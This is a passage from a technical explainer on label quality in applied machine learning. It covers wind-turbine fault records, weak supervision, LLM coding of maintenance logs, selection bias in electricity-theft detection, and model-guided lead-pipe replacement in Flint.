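Liu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Chronologically calibrated PCA for wind-turbine SCADA health monitoring*, ran a stricter test on the corrected dataset. They used 23 turbines to choose their methods and settings, then tested them on the other 13, which had 18 anomalies and 19 normal cases. Each detector could still learn from earlier healthy data from the turbine it was tested on.

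| Method | Score | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, threshold set on separate healthy data | 0.506 | 5 of 18 | 4 of 19 |
| Isolation forest, original settings | 0.252 | 13 of 18 | 17 of 19 |
| Isolation forest, tuned settings | 0.542 | 12 of 18 | 9 of 19 |

PCA got most of its score from accuracy, which was high because it flagged few data points as anomalies. Accuracy counts twice, so PCA's 0.865 supplied 1.73 of its 2.53 points before the division by five. The tuned isolation forest found more than twice as many anomalies, but the two scores were too close for the test to separate. An operator should therefore look at the counts of missed faults and false alarms as well as the score.

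PCA detected none of the five anomalies at farm A. Its threshold there was probably too high, since it flagged only 0.1% of healthy readings, but the status codes may also have contributed. Fraunhofer IEE says users can ignore farm A's codes when scoring anomalies, because the codes are meant only for filtering training data. Liu and colleagues report scoring only readings with a normal status and mention no exception for farm A. If they made none, alarms in the last 14 days before a fault, when the signs are usually strongest, could not count as detections.

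### Damaged turbines in the "normal" data

The 14-day rule at farm A is meant to keep developing faults out of the training data, but it works only for faults that develop quickly. In the Teesside example, it would leave 131 days of readings from a damaged gearbox in the normal data. If the training year ended with the replacement, those days would make up more than a third of it, and a model could learn that a shaft 3–4 °C too warm is healthy.

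A longer exclusion removes more of the data affected by damage, but also more healthy data. Gück and colleagues require at least two thirds of each training year to be normal, so that a model can learn how the turbine behaves in different seasons. Excluding 90 days before each fault and three days after it could remove 186 days in a year with two faults, or just over half the year. With the 14-day rule, a turbine could have seven faults in a year and still meet the requirement.

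Other records can be used to remove some of the remaining bad data. The Teesside team used alarms and maintenance logs to leave out periods with faults, such as generator, grid or sensor faults. For their autoencoder, Gück and colleagues also removed readings with enough wind to generate power but output close to zero. This filter detects turbines that have stopped for an unrecorded reason, but it would miss a worn bearing in a turbine that is still running.

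The status codes are also incomplete. At farms B and C, the system often logs a status only when it changes, so a brief communication failure can leave a stopped turbine marked as normal. The operators replaced missing readings with zeros, and a model could treat a long run of these as real measurements.

Readings taken soon after a confirmed repair are safer examples of healthy operation for the repaired part. However, they may cover only one season, and they do not show whether the rest of the turbine is healthy.

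### Weak supervision with three sources

When no single record is reliable, developers can combine several through weak supervision. In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) show how to estimate each source's accuracy without knowing any true labels. They tested the method on standard datasets and video, but the same calculations apply to turbine records.

Suppose three sources vote on whether a gearbox was faulty in each week: a vibration monitor (A), a temperature alarm (B) and the work orders (C). A vote of +1 means "fault" and −1 means "normal". If two votes agree, their product is +1, and if they disagree, it is −1. Averaged over many weeks, the products are:

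- A and B: 0.56
- A and C: 0.48
- B and C: 0.42

The method makes two assumptions: that the sources make their errors independently, and that each is equally accurate in faulty and normal weeks. Let a, b and c be the sources' accuracies on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. A source that is right 90% of the time has a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Under these assumptions, each average product equals the product of the two sources' values:

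a × b = 0.56, a × c = 0.48, b × c = 0.42

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only a:

a² = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so a = 0.8

Then b = 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7 and c = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. These values convert back to accuracies of 90% for the vibration monitor, 85% for the alarm and 80% for the work orders. The equations would also hold if all three values were negative, so the developer has to assume that the sources are generally better than guessing.

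The developer can now give more weight to the better sources and calculate a probability for each week. If one week in 100 is faulty and all three sources vote "fault", the odds of a real fault are

(1 / 99) × (0.90 / 0.10) × (0.85 / 0.15) × (0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 2.06

or a probability of about 67%. Even a unanimous vote is wrong a third of the time, because healthy weeks are so much more common. A model can train on the 67% directly instead of treating the week as a certain fault.

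The method assumes that each source is equally accurate in faulty and normal weeks. This is doubtful for maintenance records, which miss many faults but report few that did not happen. In an extreme case, three sources might label every week "normal". The method would rate each of them 100% accurate because they always agreed, even though they missed every fault.

Fu and colleagues also allow a source to abstain. This suits work orders because a gearbox repair is good evidence of a fault, but a week without one is poor evidence that the gearbox was healthy. However, if every source can only vote "fault" or abstain, the sources never disagree, so their accuracy can't be estimated from their disagreements.

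### When alarms share a cause

Independence often fails as well, because several alarms can depend on the same sensor. Suppose source A is still right 90% of the time, but B and C are now two alarms from one temperature sensor. Each is right 80% of the time, and they always agree. The average products are then 0.48 for A and B, 0.48 for A and C, and 1 for B and C. The same calculation gives

a² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 1 = 0.23, so a = 0.48

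and b = c = 1. The method rates the vibration monitor only 74% accurate and both alarms 100% accurate. If the sensor drifts, as in the nuclear examples, the false alarms would override the one source that could correct them.

Developers can reduce this risk by counting all alarms from one sensor as a single source. With Fu and colleagues' method, developers can also specify which sources depend on each other, and the method then estimates accuracy from groups of three independent sources. Specifying the dependencies requires someone who knows how the turbine's alarms work, and there may not be three independent sources, because alarms often lead to work orders.

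### Turning technicians' notes into labels

Someone has to interpret a work order before it can be used to help label turbine data. Technicians use abbreviations, local names and incomplete sentences, which ordinary language software handles badly. NIST and its partners have developed technical language processing, which adapts such software to engineering text with the help of people who know the equipment. In one version, a program lists the most important terms in a set of work orders and an engineer groups the variants, so that "gbx" and "gearbox" get the same tag.

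Coding maintenance records by hand is slow and inconsistent. *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a specialist needs two working weeks to process the records of one wind farm. It also cites a study in which two expert organisations labelled the same dataset and produced failure rates that differed by more than 300% for some parts of the turbine.

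Malyi and colleagues tested 11 language models on more than 400 maintenance logs. The models had to choose from 16 types of maintenance and 26 categories of issue. There were no expert labels, so the team compared each model's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-5. Another OpenAI model, o3, matched GPT-5 most closely, with an average F1 score of 0.83. It scored 0.89 for the issue but 0.77 for the type of maintenance, where the difference between a repair and a replacement can depend on the technician's wording. These scores measure agreement between models, which may make the same mistakes.

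The models also output a confidence level for each label. F1 was 0.91 for o3's high-confidence labels and 0.50 for its low-confidence ones, so an engineer could use o3's confidence levels to decide which labels to check. Phi-4, a smaller model, had an F1 of only 0.64 on its high-confidence labels.

In a later study, *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label 16,316 work orders from 280 turbines at 31 onshore wind farms. They compared the labels with the original text. The run cost $369 and took less than seven hours. A specialist spending two weeks on each farm would have needed more than a year.

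In one record, a technician had written about replacing worn pads on the main brake disc. The database listed the system as "Hydraulic Systems" and left the action blank. The model changed the system to "Drive Train Brake" and added the action "Replace brake pads". The first author checked a sample of 800 records in this way, with these results:

| Field | Approved | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
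| System | 94.8% | choosing a more specific system than the text supported |
| Maintenance type | 87.3% | confusing the work done with its purpose, as when a crew corrected a gearbox's oil level during an annual service |
| Action | 85.6% | adding work that the technician had not mentioned |
| Failure mode | 77.5% | giving "rolling-contact fatigue" as the cause when the text supported only a bearing defect |

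All four fields were right in only 58.8% of the records. The model made some failure-mode errors by answering "not enough information" too often. The checker agreed with only 46.7% of these final answers. The model also marked some records of leaks and corrosion as containing no failure.

The approval rates probably overstate the labels' accuracy. One person did all the checking and approved existing system and maintenance-type labels unless the text clearly contradicted them. When the model had kept the original maintenance type, 99.2% of labels passed. Labels that replaced one named type with another needed positive support from the text, and only 64.9% passed. The model made 3,541 such replacements across the archive, so about 1,240 of them may be wrong. The workflow had accepted replacements only when the model reported high confidence and did not flag them for human review, so the errors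 passed both safeguards.

Mistakes in the maintenance type also affect the choice of healthy training data. If the model labels a repair as routine servicing, a developer may treat readings from the weeks before it as normal, even though the turbine was already damaged. The opposite mistake may lead the developer to discard weeks of healthy readings.

Better codes can still correct a misleading picture of which parts fail. The old records often listed work on the pitch system, which turns the blades, under "rotor blades" or "hydraulics". After the records were relabelled and work that did not appear to involve a failure was removed, the new pitch category's share of the total rose by 9.7 percentage points and the rotor blade share fell by 7.0 points. Malyi and colleagues note that analysts still need sensor readings and alarm logs to establish when and why a turbine failed.

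## Electricity theft: labels that exist only where inspectors went

An electricity company usually has only one reliable source of labels for theft, a technician's visit to the customer's meter, whereas a wind farm may have several conflicting records of one fault. Most customers never get a visit, and the company knows very little about them compared with the customers it chose to inspect.

### How utilities find theft

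Non-technical loss is energy that a utility delivers but does not bill. Some of it comes from broken meters and billing mistakes. *Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?* (Glauner, Migliosi and colleagues, 2017) reports that most of it is theft, and that non-technical losses can reach 40% of all electricity distributed in countries such as Brazil and India. Some thieves tamper with the meter so that it records less, and others bypass it with a cable.

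An energy balance can reveal that somebody is stealing. Suppose a transformer delivers 500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in a day, the wires below it lose 15 and the customers' meters record 440. The other 45 kWh went to someone, but the balance doesn't show whom. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), BC Hydro in Canada balanced its network with about 9,100 measuring points, but each local power line still had about 1,300 customer meters below it. More meters would narrow the search, but *EnThM* (2026) describes a recent proposal for double metering as too expensive to be practical.

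Utilities use tip-offs, tamper alerts and unusual consumption patterns to identify customers suspected of stealing electricity, then send a technician. *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach based on Explainability to Improve NTL Detection* (Coma-Puig and Carmona, 2020) describes three possible results of these visits at a Spanish utility: the technician finds a loss, finds nothing wrong, or cannot reach the meter, in which case the visit gives no label.

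Theft can corrupt both the input and the label. A tampered meter sends readings that are too low, and if nobody inspects the customer, developers usually label those readings "honest". The model then learns to classify a thief's readings as normal.

### Two Chinese datasets

State Grid Corporation of China released one of the few public datasets with real thefts, which Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2018) used in *Wide and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Electricity-Theft Detection*. The dataset covers the daily consumption of 42,372 customers from January 2014 to October 2016. It labels 3,615 of them (8.5%) as thieves, and about a quarter of the readings are missing.

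On their release page, Zheng and colleagues give the dataset's size and dates but do not say how the company identified the thieves or whether anyone inspected the other 38,757 customers. Finardi, Campiotti and colleagues (2020) add in *Electricity Theft Detection with self-attention* that the data do not show when each theft took place. A customer who stole for two months would have the same label as one who stole for all 34 months.

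Finardi and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.926 on this dataset, compared with up to 0.79 in the original study. Part of the gain came from marking missing readings in the network's input, which raised the AUC from 0.889 to 0.925. A tampered meter may stop reporting, so gaps could be a real sign of theft. But gaps could also appear because a technician replaced the meter after catching the thief, in which case the network would partly be detecting the inspection. It is hard to tell which without the dates of thefts and inspections.

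*Understanding Electricity-Theft Behavior via Multi-Source Data* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses a better-documented State Grid dataset of 310,786 customers in Zhejiang province. Staff confirmed 4,501 thieves during large-scale inspections and recorded when they caught each one. The paper treats everyone else as honest and assumes that undetected thieves are very rare.

Hu and colleagues found that thieves' recorded consumption rose after they were caught. Even during the theft, though, thieves' meters recorded more than honest customers' meters. The researchers suggest that heavy users have the most to gain from stealing. Another possible reason is that staff preferred to inspect heavy users.

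Their model combined six months of readings with the local temperature and the energy missing from each transformer area. They trained it on earlier data and tested it on later data. In the test, 22.5% of the customers it flagged were confirmed thieves, and it found 34.2% of all confirmed thieves. Without the temperature and missing-energy data, only 10.5% of flagged customers were confirmed thieves. For the network from Zheng and colleagues, the figure was 18.5% on the same test. Some apparent false alarms may be thieves whom nobody had inspected.

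### Who gets inspected

Glauner and colleagues measured how much inspected customers differ from the rest at a Brazilian utility with 3.6 million customers. The utility had 820,000 inspection results, but they covered only about 620,000 customers. It had never inspected the other 3 million or so.

The team trained decision trees to tell inspected customers from uninspected ones, and scored the trees with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. If the utility had chosen customers at random, the trees would have scored about 0. Location alone gave 0.22, customer class (such as residential or industrial) gave 0.16, and all six features together gave 0.27. The utility had concentrated its inspections on certain neighbourhoods and types of customer.

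More inspections of the same kind would not remove this selection bias. Glauner and colleagues compare it to the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, which received 2.4 million replies and predicted the wrong winner of the US presidential election. The magazine had found people through car registrations and phone directories, so it reached too few poorer voters. George Gallup predicted the result correctly from about 3,000 interviews.

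The Spanish data have similar gaps. Coma-Puig and Carmona report that the data over-represent repeat offenders and under-represent regions where the company saw little business reason to run inspection campaigns.

### Thefts made by formula

Many researchers have no confirmed thefts, so they take readings from customers they believe are honest and alter them to imitate theft. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection with Dynamic Billing and Load Monitoring* (2020) does this with 200 meters from an Irish trial. One of its formulas keeps the day's readings but moves the highest ones to the hours when electricity is cheapest. *Theft detection in smart grid environment* (Zidi, Mihoub and colleagues, 2022) published a dataset with six artificial types of theft, one of which multiplies daytime consumption by a random number between 0.1 and 0.8.

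When researchers simulate theft by applying a formula to honest readings, they know exactly which readings are false, as with staged attacks on water plants. But the model may learn the formula instead of how people steal. Suppose the formula cuts an honest household's reading from 10 kWh a day to 3 kWh, and the model learns that low readings mean theft. It would flag an honest person in a small flat who uses 3 kWh a day. It would also miss a thief who uses 20 kWh but whose meter records 12, and the Zhejiang data suggest that real thieves are often heavy users.

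The arithmetic can leave traces too. If a meter records to two decimal places, a reading of 0.50 multiplied by 0.37 becomes 0.185, which has one more decimal place than the meter can record. A model could learn to identify altered readings by that extra digit, but such a model would be useless on a real thief's meter.

Datasets with formula-generated theft also contain far more theft than occurs in practice. *Deep Recurrent Electricity Theft Detection in AMI Networks* (2018) starts with six theft samples for every normal one, so labeling every sample as theft would be right 86% of the time. The study then adds artificial normal samples until the two classes are about equal. In Zhejiang, confirmed thieves made up only 1.45% of customers. As with the industrial pump, a much smaller share of alarms would therefore be correct in the field than in the test.

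### Allowing for thieves nobody caught

Positive-unlabelled learning uses real thefts without assuming that everyone else is honest. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, show how to correct the model's scores. Let p be the probability that a customer with certain readings is a thief, and c the share of thieves the utility has caught. If every thief is equally likely to be caught, and no honest customer is labelled a thief, then

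probability of a theft label = p × c

A model trained to separate caught thieves from everyone else learns this product. Dividing by c gives the probability of theft:

p = predicted probability of a theft label / c

With c = 0.2, a score of 0.1 means a 50% chance of theft. A developer who wants to flag customers who are more likely than not to be stealing should set the threshold at 0.1 rather than 0.5. This threshold follows from the earlier formula for class-dependent noise, with r₋ = 0 and r₊ = 1 − c.

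The correction doesn't change the order of the customers, but a utility needs c to predict how many visits will find theft or to estimate the total number of thieves. If State Grid had caught one thief in five in Zhejiang, about 18,000 of the customers labelled honest would be thieves, four times the number confirmed. The share of thieves caught could be lower elsewhere. Parshall estimates that before BC Hydro installed smart meters, it was catching perhaps a tenth of the sites that stole power each year.

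Elkan and Noto estimate c, the share of positives that are labelled, by averaging the model's scores for known positives held back from training. In a test on artificial data with 20% of the positives labelled, 20 such examples gave an estimate of 0.193. The method is exact only if p, the probability of theft given a customer's readings, is 1 for every known thief, because the score then equals c. Suppose c is 0.2, but thieves resemble honest customers enough that p averages 0.6 among the known thieves. Their average score would be 0.12. Using that as c would turn a score of 0.1 into an 83% chance of theft, when the true figure is 50%.

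### When inspections are targeted

The correction also assumes that the utility catches thieves at random, but inspections are not random. The table shows two invented districts with different chances of inspection, where every inspection of a thief finds the theft.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Thieves | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Chance of inspection | 40% | 5% |
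| Thieves caught | 40 | 10 |
| Share of customers with a theft label | 4% | 1% |
| Divided by the overall c of 1/6 | 24% | 6% |
| Divided by each district's own chance | 10% | 20% |

South has twice as many thieves, but a model trained on these labels would rank North higher, and dividing both scores by the same c would not change the order. If the utility then used the scores to plan its next inspections, it would send even more technicians to North, find more thieves there and reinforce the error. This is more likely with some models, such as the Spanish system, whose inputs include the number of thefts previously found in a customer's building, street and zone, which depends on where technicians went before.

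Dividing by each district's own chance of inspection gives the right answer. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) extends this to a separate chance for each example. Like the error rates discussed earlier, these chances cannot be estimated from the labels alone, so the study adds assumptions, such as that the chance of a label depends on only some of the recorded features. A utility might assume that it chose which customers to inspect by their location and contract type, but not by their daily readings.

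A utility that also records inspections that found no theft can weight each inspected customer by one divided by the chance of inspection. Each inspected customer in North would then represent 2.5 customers, and each in South would represent 20. The estimate for South would be unreliable because finding one more thief there would raise it by 20. Weighting would not help if the utility had never inspected South.

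Glauner, State and colleagues (2018), in *On the Reduction of Biases in Big Data Sets*, tested a similar method on 150,700 customers of a Brazilian utility. They weighted each customer by how common similar customers were in the target population compared with the training data. The AUC rose as they corrected for more differences:

| Corrected for | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.595 |
| Balance of theft and non-theft cases | 0.644 |
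| Also location | 0.714 |
| Also customer class | 0.740 |

These customers had all been inspected, so the test does not show how well the model would work on customers who had not. The size of the gain is also surprising, because weights that make the training data more like the whole population should make it less like a test set of inspected customers. Glauner and colleagues say they still want an unbiased test set. Coma-Puig and Carmona also tried giving extra weight to under-represented customers, but their results were inconclusive.

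Weighting works only if the developer knows what influenced which customers were inspected. *Impact of Biases in Big Data* (2018) warns of "hidden selection criteria". If a technician acts on a neighbour's tip-off or a hunch that nobody records, two customers with identical data can have very different chances of inspection.

### Why some inspections should be random

A utility can avoid much of this guesswork by choosing some of the customers it inspects at random. Suppose 2% of its million customers steal, it makes 10,000 inspections a year, and targeted inspections find theft 25% of the time. If it makes 500 of the inspections random, those will find about 10 thefts instead of 125. The utility would then find about 115 fewer thefts than the 2,500 it would have found by targeting every inspection.

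Random visits give the utility its only direct estimate of how common theft is. Ten thefts in 500 random visits give an estimated rate of 2%, with a 95% range of about 1% to 3.6%. The utility found about 2,385 thefts in total, so it caught roughly 12% of its thieves, though the true figure could be from 7% to 25%. Adding results from later years would narrow the range.

Ten thefts are too few to train a model, but random visits also give developers a fair test set and can reveal kinds of theft that the model misses. The utility can improve on purely random visits by giving every customer at least a small, known chance of inspection and suspicious customers a larger one. It could also choose the visits that would most improve the model, as researchers did with Flint's water pipes.

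Random inspections still miss well-hidden theft. Thieves who restore their meters before a technician arrives will be labelled honest.

### Hit rates and false accusations

Hu and colleagues tested their model in Hangzhou in August 2019. It flagged 20 customers, and State Grid staff caught three of them stealing. Staff strongly suspected another six but found no clear evidence. With its earlier models, the company caught nobody in the province in 2018, so three was an improvement, but with a sample of only 20, the true hit rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%.

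Other published hit rates are higher. Coma-Puig and Carmona report a hit rate of about 50% in many campaigns among customers with cancelled contracts. Endesa, another Spanish company, says that half of its inspections found theft in 2020, twice the rate in 2017. It credits artificial intelligence for the increase. Endesa made just over 600,000 inspections from 2018 to 2020 but about 428,000 in 2024 alone (Endesa, 2025), so the older hit rate may no longer apply. The Catalan newspaper Ara reports that tip-offs led to 22,000 of Endesa's inspections in 2025 and to action on nearly 6,000 supplies, or about 27%.

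A utility can have a high hit rate and still miss most of the theft. It could raise its hit rate by visiting only repeat offenders, but it would then miss almost everyone else. In Britain, suppliers confirmed 16,581 thefts in 2022–23 against a target of 41,000, according to Parshall. Hit rates from different companies are also hard to compare, because some may count broken meters as well as theft.

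Even at a 50% hit rate, inspectors find no proof of theft for half the customers they visit. The harm is small if the technician only checks the meter, but greater if the utility treats the score as evidence. On 90 occasions, Sacramento's electricity company gave police lists of customers with high consumption to help find cannabis farms. Its threshold fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, according to filings in a lawsuit against the company, cited by Parshall. A large household with electric heating could legally exceed the lower figure.

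Coma-Puig and Carmona explain that a system can use regional income to prioritize unusual readings from poorer areas, if its developers accept that people there commit more fraud. Honest customers in those areas would then get more inspections than customers elsewhere with the same readings. If a technician wrongly records a theft, the error becomes a training label and can raise the fraud scores of everyone in the building.

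CNMC, Spain's competition and markets regulator, has called for a robust procedure for handling electricity fraud, with guarantees for the people involved. The studies above count the thefts that inspectors found, but not the customers a utility wrongly accused. A utility could start by counting the accusations it later withdraws and correcting the labels that came from them.

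## Flint's water pipes: choosing which labels to pay for

When Flint, Michigan, had to replace its lead pipes, it could get a nearly certain label for almost any house by digging up the pipe. Inspections for electricity theft are less reliable, because a thief can restore the meter before the inspector arrives. But digging was expensive, so the city had to decide which houses to check first.

In April 2014, Flint began taking its drinking water from the Flint River without treating it to prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes got into the water. Officials decided to replace the service lines, which connect buildings to the water main. Each line has a public part under the street and a private part that runs into the building. The whole line counts as hazardous if either part is lead or galvanized steel.

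### What the old records were worth

*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes how the city at first struggled to find any records of its service lines. Officials then discovered more than 100,000 handwritten index cards in the water department's basement, along with hand-marked maps. Many entries listed two materials, such as "Copper/Lead", but not which part of the line each one described. Others read "Copper/?" or were blank.

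The table compares the records with what crews later found.

| City record | Lines checked | Copper in both parts |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,489 | 75% |
| Copper/Lead | 1,076 | 10% |
| Galvanized or other | 2,094 | 5% |
| Lead | 84 | 29% |
| Unknown | 2,034 | 7% |

About a quarter of the lines recorded as copper were not copper throughout. A record of "Lead" was weaker evidence of a hazardous line than no record, though only 84 lines recorded as lead were checked. Crews mostly dug where they expected lead, so the copper records were probably more reliable across the city than the table suggests. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, say that many records were "wrong almost as often as they were right". The team therefore stopped treating the records as labels and used them as one of the model's inputs. A record that is often wrong can still improve a prediction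 if it is right more often than chance.

Labels from the first large round of digging were accurate but unrepresentative. Crews found lead in the public part of 165 of 171 lines (96%), although the records had suggested lead at only 40% of these homes. Officials had chosen the homes for reasons such as high lead levels in their water, and most were in three neighbourhoods, so the sample had the same kind of selection bias as electricity inspections. The team warned that more than 20,000 homes probably had unsafe lines, and later gave a range of 20,600 to 37,100. Flint eventually replaced about 11,600 lines. The figures are not fully comparable, since about a third of the city's homes were empty, but the estimate was clearly too high.

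### How the system chose homes

Abernethy and colleagues needed labels from the rest of the city, and full excavations cost too much for that purpose. Contractors suggested hydrovac inspection, in which a crew loosens the soil with a jet of water and sucks it out to expose a small section of pipe. The resulting system works in a cycle:

1. Merge the data. The team combined the age, value, location and other features of 55,893 land parcels with the old records, water tests and more than 3,000 inspections of private parts, which plumbers could see from inside the home.
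2. Predict the material. A program called XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It gives each part of every line a probability of being hazardous.
3. Adjust for the neighbourhood. A second statistical model allows for local differences that the property data do not explain, such as the habits of a particular builder.
4. Choose homes for hydrovac inspection. The program selects them at random, but gives a higher chance to homes whose material is uncertain.
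5. Choose homes for replacement. Crews go to the homes most likely to have hazardous lines.
6. Add the results to the training data and repeat.

The third step handles voting precincts where crews had dug only a few holes. Suppose 40% of lines across the city are hazardous, and a simple model gives this average as much weight as ten digs. If the only two digs in a precinct both find lead, the precinct's estimate is (2 + 0.4 × 10) / (2 + 10) = 50%, instead of 100%. If 90 of 100 digs find lead, the estimate is 94 / 110 = 85%, because the local evidence outweighs the citywide average. The Flint model is more complex but follows the same principle.

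The classifier was right for 91.6% of the 1,606 homes held back from training. It missed about 3% of hazardous lines and wrongly flagged about 27% of safe ones. (The paper's results section swaps these two rates, but that would not fit the accuracy figure.) The team had chosen the held-back homes at random, so many had neighbours in the training data, which made the test easier. Webb and colleagues later avoided this by keeping whole neighbourhoods out of the training data.

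### What a label cost and what it saved

A hydrovac inspection cost as little as $250. A full excavation that found a safe line cost $2,500, and a replacement cost $5,000. If p is the probability that a line is hazardous, an inspection before the replacement crew arrives saves money on average when

250 < 2,500 × (1 − p)

which means whenever p is below 90%. Pavement stopped 20% to 25% of inspections. If those still cost $250, the limit falls to about 87%. Most inspections were therefore worth their price even without counting what they revealed about other homes.

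Abernethy and colleagues tested the full method by replaying the programme on the 6,506 homes whose lines crews had already identified. They compared it with the city's actual choices:

| | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement visits that found a hazardous line | 81.2% | 98.0% |
| Cost per line replaced, including inspections and wasted visits | $5,818 | $5,196 |

The method also saved more than inspecting homes at random or always inspecting those with the highest predicted risk. It concentrated on homes with a predicted risk of about 70%, where the result was harder to predict.

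The saving would have been about $11 million across the 18,000 planned replacements. At the same saving per line, it comes to about $7 million for the 11,600 lines that Flint actually replaced. The simulation stopped after 4,500 replacement visits, when roughly 600 hazardous lines were still in the ground, so its result leaves out the lines that were hardest to find. The 81.2% does not measure the city's performance without a model, because the team chose many of the hydrovac sites, though it had less influence over replacements.

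### Ten digs in three neighbourhoods

An invented example shows why it can be worth digging where lead is less likely than elsewhere. Many earlier digs have shown that 60% of lines are lead in neighbourhood A and 5% in neighbourhood C. Nobody has dug in B, where the records conflict. Either 90% or 10% of its lines are lead, and both are equally likely, so any given line there has a 50% chance of being lead.

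If a crew always digs where lead is most likely, it makes all ten digs in A, finds six lead lines on average, and learns nothing about B.

Another crew digs twice in B first. If both lines are lead, the chance that B is the lead-rich kind rises from 50% to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 99%, and the crew stays there for the other eight digs. Otherwise it moves to A. A third crew digs four times in A and three times each in B and C.

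| Average number of lead lines found | If B is 90% lead | If B is 10% lead | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten in A | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Two in B, then follow the results | 8.5 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Four in A, three in B, three in C | 5.3 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

Because of its two test digs, the second crew finds about one fewer lead line if B turns out badly, but 2.5 more if it turns out well. The crew has no reason to test C, because it already knows what it would find. The value of a test also depends on how many digs remain. With only one dig left, the crew should choose A, since it couldn't use anything it learned in B.

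### The year without the model

In 2017, crews checked 8,833 homes and replaced the lines at 6,228 of them, or 70%, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). The city then hired the engineering company AECOM, which did not use the model's predictions. By mid-December 2018, crews had checked another 10,531 properties and found only 1,567 lines to replace, or 15%.

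The handover to AECOM was poor. Its project manager said the company had received only a map of risk levels, while the researchers said they had offered a score for every address. Political pressure also affected where crews dug. Mayor Karen Weaver asked for work in every council ward, and the project manager said the administration did not want to explain to a councillor "why there was no work in their district". Residents complained when crews checked a neighbour's house but not theirs, so the city began checking every house on selected blocks.

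From January to August 2018, crews dug at 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found lead at 46 (4%). In the Fifth Ward, they dug at 163 and found it at 156 (96%). The hit rate was bound to fall somewhat as crews moved beyond the worst areas, but lead was still easy to find in the Fifth Ward.

Webb and colleagues calculate the cost per replaced line from the hit rate r, using a price of $3,000 for an excavation that finds a safe line:

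cost = 5,000 + (1/r − 1) × 3,000

This gives about $6,300 at a hit rate of 70% and $22,000 at 15%. The true average for 2018 was lower than $22,000 because some of the checks were hydrovac inspections.

The unnecessary digs usefully tested the model in places where crews following it would not have dug. In the five precincts where crews dug most, the model's earlier predictions implied about 300 hazardous lines in 1,565 excavations, but crews found about 130. The model correctly ranked most of these precincts low, but its probabilities were on average more than double the rate crews found, which would be expected if most of its training data came from areas with a lot of lead. A few dozen digs in each precinct would have been enough to reveal the overestimate.

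The city's approach had some advantages. Residents had little reason to trust officials after the water crisis, and seeing a copper pipe could reassure them more than a low score from a computer model. In mid-2018, crews also found that some hydrovac labels were wrong. Some lines that had looked like copper contained lead, which the small holes had not exposed. Weaver then replaced hydrovac inspection with full excavation, which made each label more reliable but about ten times as expensive.

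### The return to the model and the final count

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and other plaintiffs had already won a settlement that required the city to replace its lead lines. In 2019, they negotiated new terms that required the city to start with up to 5,200 addresses that the model rated most likely to have hazardous lines, according to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*. Webb and colleagues report that hit rates then nearly returned to their earlier level. The plaintiffs also put the model's predictions on a public map, described in NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains*, so residents could look up their homes.

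Crews removed the last known active lead line on 31 July 2026, according to the state environment department's statement *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone* (Michigan EGLE, 2026). By then they had checked almost 32,000 properties and replaced roughly 11,600 lines, at a cost of about $140 million. The replaced lines include about 500 discovered as the court-ordered work was ending in 2025.

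Crews found a line to replace in only about 36% of the checks, far below the hit rates in the simulation. Flint went on checking properties where lead was unlikely, so the model probably prevented fewer excavations than its developers had predicted. Its main benefit was finding lead sooner. A family whose line was replaced in 2017 instead of 2019 had two fewer years of exposure, even if the city eventually dug up the whole street.

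### US inventory rules in 2026

The federal Lead and Copper Rule Improvements of 2024 require water utilities to find and replace their lead lines. According to *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (2026), guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency, utilities had to submit a first inventory by October 2024 and must submit a fuller one by 1 November 2027. Most have until the end of 2037 to identify every line listed as "unknown".

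The guidance encourages utilities to use predictive models, including AI, if their regulator (usually a state agency) approves. The simplest option is to inspect a random sample of the unknown lines. If none are lead, the regulator may let the utility classify the rest as non-lead. If any are lead, the utility may have to model each neighbourhood separately or use other methods.

Utilities must also check many of their existing "non-lead" labels. The check excludes lines with strong evidence, such as an installation date after lead pipes became illegal, according to a fact sheet from EPA (2024). The utility inspects a random sample of the other lines at two points each, normally by the end of 2034. Utilities that did equally strict checks before November 2027, perhaps while testing a model, can ask for an exemption.

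Small utilities must check 20% of their lines, and the required number rises to 384 for pools of more than 50,000. Suppose a utility checks 384 of 60,000 lines and finds no lead. It can be 95% confident that less than about 0.8% of the lines are lead, but 0.8% could still mean about 470 homes. The sample gives the utility good reason to believe that the inventory is mostly right, but little information about any one address.

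EPA's *Lead and Copper Rule Service Line Inventory and Replacement Policy* (2025), which applies to Wyoming and to tribes in the surrounding region, also uses random inspections to test old records. A utility compares what its crews find with the records, then decides which kinds of record it can rely on. Flint had no random sample of inspections when it began, and its first digs could not serve as one.

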